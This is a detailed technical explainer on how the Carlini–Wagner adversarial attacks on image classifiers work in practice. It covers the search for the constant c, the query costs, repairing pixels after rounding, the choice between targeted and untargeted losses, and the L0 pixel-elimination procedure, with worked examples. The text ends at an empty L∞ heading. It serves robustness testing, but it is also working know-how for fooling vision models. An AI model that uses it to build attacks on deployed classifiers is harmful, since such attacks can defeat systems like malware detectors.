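Adam also changes the effect of c at the start of a run. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the length of plain gradient descent's first step was proportional to c. Adam's first step has nearly the same length for any c, because the division removes the scale of the gradient. For a mid-grey pixel, the step is about 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels. If every value in a 299 × 299 colour image moved that far, the L2 distance would be 2.6. On images of that size, the attack's final perturbations averaged only 0.32 when any wrong label counted as a success. A large image can therefore cross the boundary almost immediately, and the attack spends most of the run shortening the perturbation.

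Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000 iterations for each value of c. They report that 92% of the time, Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations, and that they ran the rest for completeness. They don't define the optimum, but presumably meant the best result of the longer run, since nobody knew the true minimum for these networks. Their own example script, *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), uses 1,000 iterations.

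### Asking for a larger lead

The confidence κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit before the penalty stops decreasing. In the two-pixel example, raising κ from 0 to 1 means the attack has to gain 2 logits instead of 1. This doubles the length of the shortest perturbation from 0.2 to 0.4 and the smallest c that works from 0.08 to 0.16.

The paper's penalty has a minimum of −κ, while Carlini's program adds κ to the logit difference and has a minimum of 0. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. In both, κ is measured in logits, so the same value can be a large margin on one network and a trivial one on another.

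An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation should leave κ at 0. Larger values are useful when the example must still be misclassified after, for example, rounding or transfer to a different network.

### Searching for c

The program looks for the smallest c that works. It first multiplies c by ten until it finds a success, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest failure and the smallest success. On the two-pixel image, where the threshold is 0.08, a perfect optimiser would produce this sequence:

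| Round | c | Success? | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | No | above 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | No | above 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.055 | No | 0.055 to 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0775 | No | 0.0775 to 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.08875 | Yes | 0.0775 to 0.08875 |
| 7 | 0.083125 | Yes | 0.0775 to 0.083125 |
| 8 | 0.0803125 | Yes | 0.0775 to 0.0803125 |
| 9 | 0.07890625 | No | 0.07890625 to 0.0803125 |

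The smallest successful c is within 0.4% of the threshold. A real run could differ slightly, because Adam can overshoot the boundary and succeed at a c just below 0.08.

Nine rounds do not always locate the threshold so precisely. If the threshold were 50, the program would need six rounds to get from 0.001 to 100, and would try 55, 32.5 and 43.75 in the other three. The smallest successful value would be 10% above the threshold. According to a comment in the program, the starting value is unimportant if the number of rounds is large, but with nine rounds it still matters somewhat, particularly for networks with unusually small logits, which need a large c.

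When the attack runs on a batch of images, each image has its own c and its own bounds. If the user asks for ten or more rounds, the program uses the last round to repeat the smallest c that worked.

The search assumes that if some value of c works, every larger value works too. This is true for the two-pixel image but is not guaranteed for a real network, because the optimiser can follow a different path when c is larger. The case for using the smallest working c therefore rests on Carlini and Wagner's measurements, described in the previous section.

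### Which image to keep, and when to stop

The last image of a run is often a poor choice, because the search can keep moving back and forth across the boundary, as it did in the two-pixel example with c = 1. Zhang and colleagues describe this oscillation as a main reason the attack converges slowly.

Carlini's program checks every iteration and saves the successful adversarial image closest to the original so far. It keeps one record for the current round, which it uses to determine whether to raise or lower c, and another for the whole attack, from which it returns the image at the end. The returned image can therefore come from a larger c than the smallest one that worked.

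The program can also end a round early. After each 10% of the allowed iterations, it checks whether the objective has fallen by at least 0.01% since the previous check, and ends the round if it hasn't. For a batch, it uses the total objective over all the images, so one image that is still improving can keep the others running. Because the objective fluctuates, a check can come when it is temporarily high and end the round too soon, but the best image found so far is still saved.

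Gradient descent can get stuck far from the best solution, and stopping early does not prevent this. To make it less likely, Carlini and Wagner ran the descent from several random starting points, each drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

For an image with hundreds of pixels, almost all of such a ball's volume lies near its surface. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, more than half the random points lie at least 99.9% of the way from the center to the surface. Each restart therefore begins about as far from the original image as the closest adversarial example found so far, but in a random direction. The paper doesn't give the number of restarts or measure how much they help, so users have little guidance on how many to run.

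### What a run costs

Each iteration needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which count as two queries. For one image, one target and one starting point, the maximum total number of iterations is the number allowed per value of c multiplied by the number of values of c tried.

| Settings | Values of c | Iterations for each | Queries at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, when comparing loss functions | 20 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
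| Released program | 9 | 10,000 | 180,000 |
| Released example script | 9 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Baidu's version | 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 200 |

Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact running times because they had optimised some attacks more than others and thought it better to give no comparison than an unfair one. They reported that no attack took longer than a few minutes on any instance, and that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Running hundreds of L2 attacks at once on a graphics processor made them 10 to 100 times faster.

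Zhang and colleagues measured 1.53 seconds per image for 100 iterations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At that speed, the released program's 90,000 iterations would take about 23 minutes per image, and the example script's 9,000 would take a little over two minutes. Different hardware, larger batches and early stopping could explain why Carlini and Wagner reported shorter times.

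At a few minutes per image, the attack is fast enough for testing a defence but too slow for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the attack impractical for that purpose.

Cutting the number of iterations increases the distortion. With 100 iterations in total, split over five values of c, Zhang and colleagues got a mean distortion of 1.37 on ImageNet before rounding. Carlini and Wagner's mean was 0.32. Both teams attacked the Inception v3 network and accepted any wrong label, but they used different images and implementations, so the iteration limit may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test was a hard one for the attack, which usually needs more iterations to produce good images.

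They also tried spending all 100 iterations on one value of c. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion fell from 0.56 to 0.38, but the success rate dropped from 100% to 97%. On ImageNet, the mean distortion rose from 1.37 to 1.87. A single c has to suit every image in the dataset, and they found none that did for ImageNet.

Carlini tells users that changing any setting one way makes the attack stronger and changing it the other way makes it faster. This advice is fairly reliable for the number of iterations and the number of values of c. It is less reliable for the learning rate, because a low rate gives accurate results only if the attack runs for enough iterations.

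### Rounding to whole grey levels

The attack treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each value to the nearest whole number. They warn that rounding slightly degrades the adversarial example, and say they could not ignore this effect, as earlier work had, because their perturbations were much smaller.

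In the ImageNet result, an L2 distortion of 0.32 is spread over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image. The root mean square change per value is 0.32/√268,203, or about 0.0006, which is 0.16 of a grey level. If every value changed by exactly that amount, rounding to whole grey levels would restore the original image.

Real perturbations are uneven, so some changes survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues modelled rounding for a perturbation that points in a random direction. For images of this size, such a perturbation almost always vanishes if its length is below 0.1. At a length of 0.32, under the same kind of model, only about 400 of the 268,203 values would change, each by one level, and the length would drop to about 0.08. Rounding acts on long perturbations like a small amount of added noise and makes them slightly longer.

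If rounding makes an adversarial example lose its target label, a small correction is often enough to restore it. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b are the changes in their grey levels, and the classifier chooses the target when 3a + 4b is more than 253. The shortest perturbation that reaches this threshold is (30.36, 40.48). It rounds to (30, 40), which gives 250, so the attack fails. Raising the second pixel by one more level gives 254, so the attack succeeds, with a perturbation only 0.4% longer than before rounding.

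Carlini and Wagner's repair is a greedy search over whole-number images that changes one pixel value at a time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* states that the repair never failed for any of their attacks, and that all the reported success rates apply to images after rounding and repair.

Users of the released program do not get this protection. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran the L2 attack with its default settings on 100 ImageNet images. It succeeded on all of them before rounding and on 10% afterwards. Rounding affected 14 of the 20 attack and verification tools they tested. The success rate of L-BFGS fell from 100% to 77% and that of DeepFool from 100% to 23%, though they tested DeepFool on a different network.

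The repair worked well in their tests. On MNIST, rounding reduced the L2 attack's success rate to 22.89%. The greedy search, which they obtained from Carlini, raised it to 99.67% and increased the mean squared change per pixel by less than 1%. When they started c at 1 and tried only three values, the success rate was 60% without the repair and 100% with it.

Rounding can undo the attack even on MNIST, where perturbations are much larger. A typical distortion of 1.76 over 784 pixels has a root mean square of 16 grey levels. But with κ = 0 the attack stops just past the boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo it. The rounding errors also probably don't cancel out. If the attack brightened a black background pixel by less than half a level, rounding turns it black again, and each such change moves the image back towards its original label.

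A higher κ leaves a margin for rounding error. On ImageNet, Bu and colleagues increased κ and raised the success rate after rounding from 10% to 99%, but the L2 distortion roughly doubled. A still higher κ brought the success rate to 100%, with distortion at nearly three times its original level. The greedy repair is therefore the better choice for measuring the smallest perturbation, at least on MNIST, where Bu and colleagues tested it.

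Zhang and colleagues found that rounding reduced the attack's success rate much less. With their limit of 100 iterations over five values of c, the attack still succeeded on all the ImageNet images after rounding, but the mean distortion rose from 1.37 to 1.70. Their perturbations were larger before rounding. They also counted any wrong label as a success, even if rounding had moved the image from the target class to another wrong class, while Bu and colleagues required the target label.

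Later attacks often round during the search. Zhang and colleagues compared this with rounding only at the end, using their own attack on ImageNet. After 20 iterations, the mean distortion was 1.44 when they rounded only at the end and 0.41 when they rounded after every iteration, which let later steps compensate for the errors. Rounding after every iteration only works if the steps are large enough, since rounding cancels very small ones.

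*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) keeps rounding as a final stage but chooses the direction for each value. In the simplest version, each value can be rounded up or down to the nearest whole level, and the method searches for the hardest-to-detect combination that keeps the image adversarial. It can be applied to the output of any attack, including Carlini and Wagner's.

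## Choosing between a targeted and an untargeted attack

The procedure in the previous section starts from a target label t. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can use the same procedure with a different loss function.

### The two loss functions

In this table, s is the correct label.

| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | max(Z(other) − Z(t), −κ) | max(Z(s) − Z(other), −κ) |
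| Z(other) | Highest logit among classes other than t | Highest logit among classes other than s |
| Plus sign (the attack lowers this logit) | The target's strongest rival | The correct class |
| Minus sign (the attack raises this logit) | The target | The leading wrong class |
| Success when κ = 0 | The label is t | The label is anything except s |

The targeted and untargeted losses are each a difference between two logits. Minimising the targeted loss raises the target class's logit and lowers the highest other logit, which at first usually belongs to the correct class. Minimising the untargeted loss lowers the correct class's logit and raises that of whichever wrong class is currently highest. Carlini's released program can minimise either loss.

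The toy image from the first section has logits of 2.1 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 0 for bird. Its untargeted loss is 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9. The loss for an attack aimed at dog is also 0.9, and for one aimed at bird it is 2.1. As long as cat has the highest logit and dog the second highest, the untargeted attack and the attack aimed at dog have the same gradient and take the same steps. Suppose the logits later become 1.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 1.5 for bird. The untargeted attack has succeeded because the label is now bird, but the attack aimed at dog still has a loss of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3.

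If a user passes the correct label instead of the target label as t in the targeted loss, the attack immediately reports a misleading success and returns the image almost unchanged.

### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

The August 2016 preprint of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* stated the problem in untargeted form:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) ≠ s and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

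The preprint's candidate loss functions were all built on the correct label s, and one of them was the untargeted loss above with κ = 0. But its L2 attack was already targeted. Carlini and Wagner compared the loss functions on the untargeted problem, then adapted the one they chose to the targeted problem. In the published version, they defined both the problem and the loss functions in terms of a target.

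A classifier with 80% accuracy already mislabels a fifth of its inputs, and an untargeted attack can succeed on these by returning the original image. In the preprint, Carlini and Wagner tried to reduce this effect by picking a random wrong label for each image and requiring the attack to reach it.

The published version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones and sets them aside. They are less powerful in the sense that they don't let the attacker choose the label, while a targeted attack can also solve the untargeted problem if the attacker runs it once for every wrong label and keeps the result closest to the original image. An untargeted attack is still easier to succeed with. Any image that reaches the target label also counts as an untargeted success, so the smallest untargeted perturbation can never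 be larger than the smallest targeted one.

If d(t) is the length of the smallest perturbation that produces label t, then:

smallest untargeted distance = minimum of d(t) over all t ≠ s

This equation describes the true minimum distances, which an attack may fail to find. A footnote in the published paper describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack for each target class and taking the closest result.

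### The easiest, average and hardest targets

Carlini and Wagner reported each targeted result for the wrong label that was easiest to target, a random one and the hardest. They call these the best, average and worst cases for the attacker. They found the easiest and hardest by attacking every wrong label.

The table gives the mean L2 distortions in their main results. The attack always succeeded.

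| | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 (untargeted) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely class) |

The hardest target label required 1.9 times as much distortion as the easiest on MNIST, and three times as much on CIFAR-10. Most of the altered digits looked the same as the originals, but making the classifier label a 7 as a 6 changed the image visibly.

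Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the classifier's mistakes. It was 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images, apparently including those it already mislabelled. About 200 images would have needed no change in the best case. If the mean of 0.17 counts these images as zero, the mean for the correctly classified images was about 0.21.

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the network classified correctly, but the figures are harder to interpret. According to the text, they approximated the best and worst cases by trying 100 random labels out of 1,000. But in the results table they labelled these columns "untargeted" and "least likely", which suggests one untargeted run and one run aimed at the class with the lowest probability. If the 0.32 came from 100 random labels, the true best case is probably lower, because a sample of that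 size has only a 10% chance of including the nearest class. The average case is also uncertain. In the preprint, the figure for random targets on the same network was 0.37, less than half the published 0.96, and they didn't explain the difference in either version.

The ratio of the average case to the best case rises from 1.3 on MNIST to 3 on ImageNet, but larger images may not be the reason. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) resized the same images to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. They measured how much a gradient attack had to change the images to succeed on 90% of them. Targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference shrank as the images got larger, and in most cases the ratio also fell. Their three image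 collections had only 10 to 30 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, which may explain its higher ratio, because adding wrong labels probably brings the nearest one closer but does not necessarily do the same for a random one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that if the classifier assigns at least a fraction V of all possible images to each class, their guarantee for targeted attacks needs only about √(ln(1/V)/π) more L2 distance than their guarantee for untargeted attacks, whatever the image size. For 1,000 classes of equal volume, this extra distance is 1.48, more than four times the untargeted distortion of 0.32 on ImageNet, so the result is of little practical use for perturbations this small. The proof also requires the images of each class to be spread widely through the space of possible images, and the paper's own measurements suggest that real images are not.

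### When the leading wrong class is not the nearest

An untargeted attack can miss the nearest class even when the classifier is linear. The two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) from the section on the optimisation problem can serve as an example, with A as its current label, B as its target and C as a third class. A class's gap is how far its logit is below A's, and its gradient is how fast that gap shrinks as each pixel gets brighter.

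| | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (−2, 0) |
| Length of gradient | 5 | 2 |
| Distance to the boundary with A | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.8/2 = 0.4 |

Class C has the higher logit of the two wrong classes, so the untargeted attack starts by darkening the first pixel to raise it. Every 0.1 of darkening reduces C's gap by 0.2 and increases B's by 0.3, so C remains the leading wrong class. The attack reaches the boundary at (0.1, 0.5), with a perturbation of length 0.4.

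An attack aimed at B instead finds the perturbation of length 0.2 from the earlier example. An attacker who runs one targeted attack for each class keeps this shorter perturbation.

Searching for a better penalty constant c doesn't solve the problem. The attack needs a c of at least 0.08 to reach B and at least 0.4 to reach C. For any c between these values, the untargeted objective is lowest at the boundary with B, but gradient descent from the original image stops partway to C. The program treats this as a failure and raises c until the attack reaches C.

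The difference comes from the signs in the two losses. For a linear classifier, the targeted loss is the largest of several linear functions, so it is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The untargeted loss, before the cut-off at −κ, is the smallest of several linear functions, one for each wrong class. It has a ridge wherever two wrong classes tie for the highest score, and gradient descent goes down whichever side it starts on. In this example, the ridge is only 0.03 from the original image.

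Random restarts can help the attack find B. An attack that starts from a random point within 0.4 of the original has about a 45% chance of starting on B's side, so two restarts would still both miss B about 30% of the time. DeepFool would select B immediately because it compares estimated distances instead of logits, but it needs a gradient for every class.

### Evidence from other attacks

The same problem affects fixed-budget attacks. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that aims each restart at a different wrong class. They compared it with an ordinary untargeted attack on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving each attack two restarts. When an adversarial example existed within the budget, MultiTargeted always found one, while the ordinary attack found one 96.16%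 of the time. The ordinary attack's success rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable within the budget. Robust networks probably have fewer reachable classes, so an untargeted attack may be least reliable on the networks that researchers most want to test.

For a linear classifier with a convex set of permitted images, Gowal and colleagues proved that one run per wrong class finds the best attack. The proof does not cover deep networks in general, and they constructed examples in which the ordinary attack does better. Their results on real networks were mixed. On a public MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned ordinary attack reduced it to 88.21%. On a public CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.03%, the best result on that network's leaderboard at the time.

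Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend trying both types of attack when testing a defence. They point out that many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another label, and these are not exact opposites. This matters less for the logit margin loss, since both versions raise one class's logit and lower another's. The stronger reason to try several targets with this loss is that the wrong class with the highest logit may not be the one that the smallest change to the input can reach.

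Choosing a target makes more difference when the loss only lowers the correct class's score. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tested this on ImageNet with attacks that use the network's output scores but not its gradients. With a cross-entropy loss, one attack succeeded on 85.0% of images. When the attack switched early in the run to targeting the leading wrong class, its success rate rose to 98.0%. With a loss based on the logit margin, the success rate was 98.7% with or without the switch, because that loss already follows the leading wrong class at every step.

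In another test, using a random target instead of no target reduced the success rate of the cross-entropy attack from 81% to 53%.

These results don't show that the leading wrong class is usually the nearest. Tariolle and Yger counted successes within a fixed L∞ budget rather than looking for the smallest perturbation. Their benchmark for a perfect choice of target was the class the untargeted attack eventually reached, though they acknowledge that another class might be closer.

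### The cost of trying several targets

Each additional target requires another full attack. The table scales up the previous section's figures for one run of Carlini's program, with its default settings and no early stopping.

| Runs per image | Queries at most | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (untargeted, or one chosen target) | 180,000 | 23 minutes |
| 9 targets | 1.6 million | 3.4 hours |
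| 100 targets | 18 million | 38 hours |
| 999 targets | 180 million | 16 days |

Each image in MNIST or CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels to try, and the networks are smaller and faster than those for ImageNet. On ImageNet, trying every label is impractical for more than a few images. Gowal and colleagues suggest trying only the wrong classes with the highest logits. In the three-class example, the attack would have to try the top two wrong classes to find the nearest one, because the top class is C.

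A tester could also spend the extra time on random restarts. The August 2016 preprint reports that these reduced the L2 attack's distortion by 12% on average.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) presents an evaluation framework that combines several newer minimum-norm attacks and uses both targeted and untargeted runs. The targeted runs aim at the nine most likely wrong classes, but any misclassification counts as a success. An algorithm divides a fixed number of queries among untargeted runs, restarts and targeted runs, according to how much each improves the results.

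For L2 with a limit of 4,000 queries, the algorithm selected restarts but no targeted runs. It allocated 2,200 queries to targeted runs when the limit was 8,000, and 4,700 when it was 12,000. For L∞, it allocated almost none to them, even at the largest limit. This suggests that an L2 test with little computing time should begin with an untargeted attack and a few restarts, and add targeted runs later. The result may not apply exactly to Carlini and Wagner's attack, which needs far more queries per run.

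Carlini's program saves an image from a targeted run only if the classifier gives it the target label. Before reaching the target class, the run may produce an image closer to the original that the classifier puts in a different wrong class. Someone estimating robustness to any misclassification should save that image too, which requires a small change to the procedure in the previous section but no extra queries.

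### Which attack to use

A targeted attack is the better choice when only one wrong label would cause harm. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that the detector labels as benign. If "malicious" and "benign" are the only labels, the targeted and untargeted losses are identical. If the detector also distinguishes between families of malware, an untargeted attack might only change the label from one family to another, and the detector would still flag the program.

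For an estimate of robustness, any wrong label should count as a success. Inputs that the network already mislabels count as errors in robust accuracy, so they don't need special treatment. Targeted runs are useful for finding smaller perturbations, but using a single random target would make the network look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, for example, Carlini and Wagner's distortion for a random target (the average case) was almost twice that for the easiest target (the best case).

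Untargeted results can be less informative when a dataset has many similar classes. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a small perturbation might only change a photograph's label from one terrier to another. A random or least likely target better shows how much change a more serious mistake requires. Another option is to treat all the dog breeds as one group and count only labels outside it as successes. The loss would then be the highest logit inside the group minus the highest logit outside it.

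Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to state which type of attack they used, targeted or untargeted. The type can greatly affect the measured distortion. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, the mean distortion for the same attack method on the same network is listed as 0.32 for untargeted attacks and 2.22 for attacks targeting the least likely class.

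## Running the L0 attack, and how L∞ is handled

The L2 attack works because the squared distance varies smoothly with each pixel's value. The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels, so it changes only in jumps. If a pixel has changed by 0.2, shrinking the change to 0.1 or 0.001 leaves the count the same, and only restoring the exact original value lowers it. The count's gradient is therefore zero wherever it is defined. Gradient descent on the count plus c times the logit margin loss would follow the gradient of the loss alone, and would change every pixel that helps reduce the loss, even slightly.

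Minimising the L2 distance spreads the perturbation over many pixels, because the first small change to a pixel adds almost nothing to the squared distance. Carlini and Wagner still use the L2 attack in their L0 attack, to find which pixels they can leave unchanged.

### Removing pixels

The procedure in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* starts with every pixel free to change and freezes more of them in each round:

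1. Set c to a very low value, such as 0.0001.
2. Run the L2 attack on the free pixels only. If it fails, double c and try again, up to a limit such as 10¹⁰.
3. If no value of c works, stop and return the last successful image.
4. Otherwise, score each free pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient at the successful image.
5. Put the least useful pixel back to its original value and freeze it there.
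6. Return to step 2, starting the descent from the image just found instead of the original.

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes is given an image of four pixels, all at 0.5. The target class's logit is 2.4 lower than the other class's, and the gradient of the difference, target minus other, is (4, 3, 1, 0.5). A perfect L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

| Round | Free pixels | Changes | Scores | Pixel to freeze |
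|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.366, 0.274, 0.091, 0.046 | 1.463, 0.823, 0.091, 0.023 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.369, 0.277, 0.092 | 1.477, 0.831, 0.092 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.384, 0.288 | 1.536, 0.864 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | Fails | | |

In the last round, the first pixel would have to rise by 0.6, but it reaches white after 0.5. The attack therefore returns the image from round 3, with two changed pixels. Changing any single pixel is not enough for the attack to succeed, so two is the true minimum here.

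Because this classifier is linear, each score is exactly the number of logits its pixel contributes, and the scores in each round add up to 2.4. Step 6 saves time here because, after the attack freezes the fourth pixel, the image from round 1 is only 0.023 logits short of the target, so the other pixels hardly have to change.

The search for c can be cruder than in the L2 attack because each round only has to identify a pixel to drop. In the example, c starts at 0.001 and doubles until the attack succeeds, which fails at 0.128 and works at 0.256. The smallest c that works rises from 0.183 to just 0.192 over the first three rounds, so 0.256 is enough for all three.

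### The sign error in the selection rule

The paper prints the rule for choosing the pixel to freeze as

i = argmin gᵢ · δᵢ, where g = ∇f(x + δ)

Taken literally, this rule freezes the wrong pixel. The penalty f falls as the target's logit rises relative to its rival's, so a useful change has a negative product. In round 1 the products are −1.463, −0.823, −0.091 and −0.023, and the smallest belongs to the first pixel, whose change lowers f the most. With that pixel frozen, the other three can contribute at most 2.25 logits, so the next round would fail and the attack would return an image with all four pixels changed.

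The sentence after the formula describes gᵢ as the reduction in f per unit of change, which has the opposite sign to the gradient. Under that definition, the rule correctly selects the fourth pixel. The released program, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), avoids the problem by multiplying the magnitudes of the change and the gradient, then freezing the pixels with the lowest products.

A second difficulty is that, with κ = 0, f stays at zero once the target leads, so its gradient at a successful image is zero and so is every product. An implementation written from scratch can avoid this by using the gradient of the logit difference before the cut-off.

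Carlini's program does not do this. It takes the gradient of the whole objective, the squared distance plus c times the loss, at the first image whose loss is below 0.0001. By then the loss has nearly always reached zero, which leaves only the gradient of the distance. The score is then

2 × (change)² × (slope of the tanh substitution)

and the classifier's gradient has no direct part in it. In the four-pixel example this gives 0.062, 0.053, 0.008 and 0.002, so the order is still right. But the tanh slope approaches zero near black and white. For a pixel that starts at 0.5, the score rises until the change reaches about 0.35 and then falls back towards zero, so the program may freeze a pixel precisely because the attack has pushed it almost to white. The paper offers the released code as a way to reproduce its tables, so its L0 results may depend on this score.

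Carlini and Wagner report that ranking pixels by change alone, instead of by change times gradient, gave 1.5 times the L0 distortion. This is surprising because the two rankings should mostly agree at an exact L2 solution. When the target is tied with a single rival, every pixel still strictly between black and white has a change proportional to its gradient, even in a nonlinear network. The rankings can differ for pixels that have reached black or white. A pixel at 0.9 with a gradient of 10 can rise by only 0.1 but contributes 1 logit, while a pixel with a gradient of 2 that rises by 0.2 contributes 0.4. Ranking by change alone would drop the first pixel, even though it contributes more. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so this could explain much of the difference, as could L2 runs that stopped before reaching the exact solution.

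### How many pixels each round freezes

The paper describes freezing one pixel per round, but the program usually tries to freeze several. It goes through the free pixels from the lowest score upwards and stops after freezing one that scores above 0.01, or when the number frozen in that round reaches 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. This limit is nine pixels per round if all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have changed, and one if 11 or fewer have.

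If scores stayed below 0.01 and every free pixel kept changing, the program would need about 140 rounds to go from 784 pixels to about 20. Freezing one pixel at a time would take more than 760 rounds. In practice, the 0.01 cut-off can remove much of this difference. Villalba (2020), *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, is a version of the attack from Johns Hopkins University that also handles speech. In a code comment, Villalba notes that the cut-off makes the attack remove one sample at a time, which is too slow for audio. Villalba's version continues each round until it freezes a sample that scores more than half the highest score, or until it has frozen half as many samples as the attack had changed.

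Freezing several pixels together can make the result slightly worse. If the next round fails, the program stops without checking whether it could have frozen fewer. For example, when between 12 and 44 pixels are changed, it may freeze two at once even though the attack could do without only one of them.

The final, failed round can use the most queries. The program allows 1,000 iterations for each c and keeps doubling c until it passes two million. In the four-pixel example, it would try 23 values from 0.256 upwards before stopping, using 46,000 queries. Lowering the maximum c would avoid many of these queries, but could end the search too early on a network with small logits. Carlini and Wagner still describe the attack as about as fast as one L2 run from a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though much slower on ImageNet.

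The abort_early setting, which stops each L2 run at its first success, has to stay on. The program returns an image from an L2 run only when the run stops this way, so every attack fails if the setting is off.

### Colour pixels

In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its red, green or blue values has changed. Altering the red and green of one pixel and the blue of another gives an L0 distance of two, although three values have changed. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses the same definition. Once one channel of a pixel has changed, changing the other two doesn't increase the L0 distance, so the attack freezes or frees all three channels together.

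Carlini's program scores a colour pixel by adding the changes to its three channels, taking the magnitude of the sum, and multiplying by the sum of the gradients' magnitudes. Opposite changes therefore cancel. If red rises by 0.3 and blue falls by 0.3, the pixel scores zero and is among the first dropped, however much changing it helps the attack. Villalba's code avoids this by summing the magnitudes of the changes.

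### Why the result may not be the minimum

Carlini and Wagner call the final set of pixels "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". A set is minimal if the attack needs every pixel in it, and minimum if no smaller set of pixels in the image would work.

The two can differ even for a linear classifier. Suppose the target class trails by 1.9 logits and the image has three pixels, one black and two at 0.6. Brightening the black pixel closes the gap by 2 logits per unit, and brightening either of the others closes it by 3. The L2 attack brightens them by 0.17, 0.26 and 0.26, which contributes 0.35, 0.78 and 0.78 logits. The L0 attack freezes the black pixel first because it contributes least. The other two can close the gap together, but neither can alone, so the attack returns two pixels. Brightening only the black pixel, by 0.95, would have been enough.

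The L2 attack mainly changes pixels with steep gradients, since they have the largest effect per unit of change. For the L0 distance, the effect a pixel can have over its whole range matters instead, and the black pixel has the most room to change.

The result is not always minimal either. If the third pixel is removed from this example, the L2 attack raises the grey pixel as far as it can, by 0.4, and the black one by 0.35, contributing 1.2 and 0.7 logits. The L0 attack then freezes the black pixel, finds that the grey one cannot succeed alone, and returns both. It never tries dropping the grey pixel instead, which would have worked. Trying each remaining pixel after a failure would fix this, but most of those trials would also fail, and failed rounds take a lot of computation.

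Croce and Hein's attack, CornerSearch, finds the single black pixel immediately. It sets each pixel, one at a time, to its extreme values, which are black and white for a grey image and the eight corners of the colour cube for a colour one. It then ranks these one-pixel changes by their actual effect on the logits. If none succeeds alone, it samples combinations of two pixels, then three, and so on, choosing highly ranked changes more often. It needs no gradients, and because it samples each combination afresh, an early mistake doesn't constrain later attempts. They report that it outperformed all existing L0 attacks, which is good evidence that elimination often returns more pixels than necessary.

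Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the minimum L0 solution is NP-hard, so no known method can efficiently guarantee the minimum for large images. Even an MNIST digit has about 10³³ different sets of 16 pixels.

### Adding pixels instead

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them in pairs. In their MNIST experiments, Papernot and colleagues raised each chosen pixel to white, recomputed the gradients, and chose the next pair. On the four-pixel example, this method would pick the first two pixels and finish in one step, with the same answer as elimination.

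Any advantage of elimination must therefore come from cases where the gradients change as the image is modified. In their preprint, Carlini and Wagner argue that an attack can identify useless pixels more reliably by removing pixels than by guessing which ones will become useful. Elimination scores a pixel after finding a complete adversarial example, in which the other pixels have also changed. JSMA makes its first choices using gradients at the original image, which may reveal little about a pixel's later effect in combination with others.

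Both methods are greedy. JSMA never removes a pixel that turned out to be unnecessary, and elimination never frees a pixel that it froze too soon. JSMA's search over pairs of pixels also takes a lot of computation on large images. On ImageNet, each step would have to consider about 2³⁶ pairs, so Carlini and Wagner could not run it there.

### The L∞ attack

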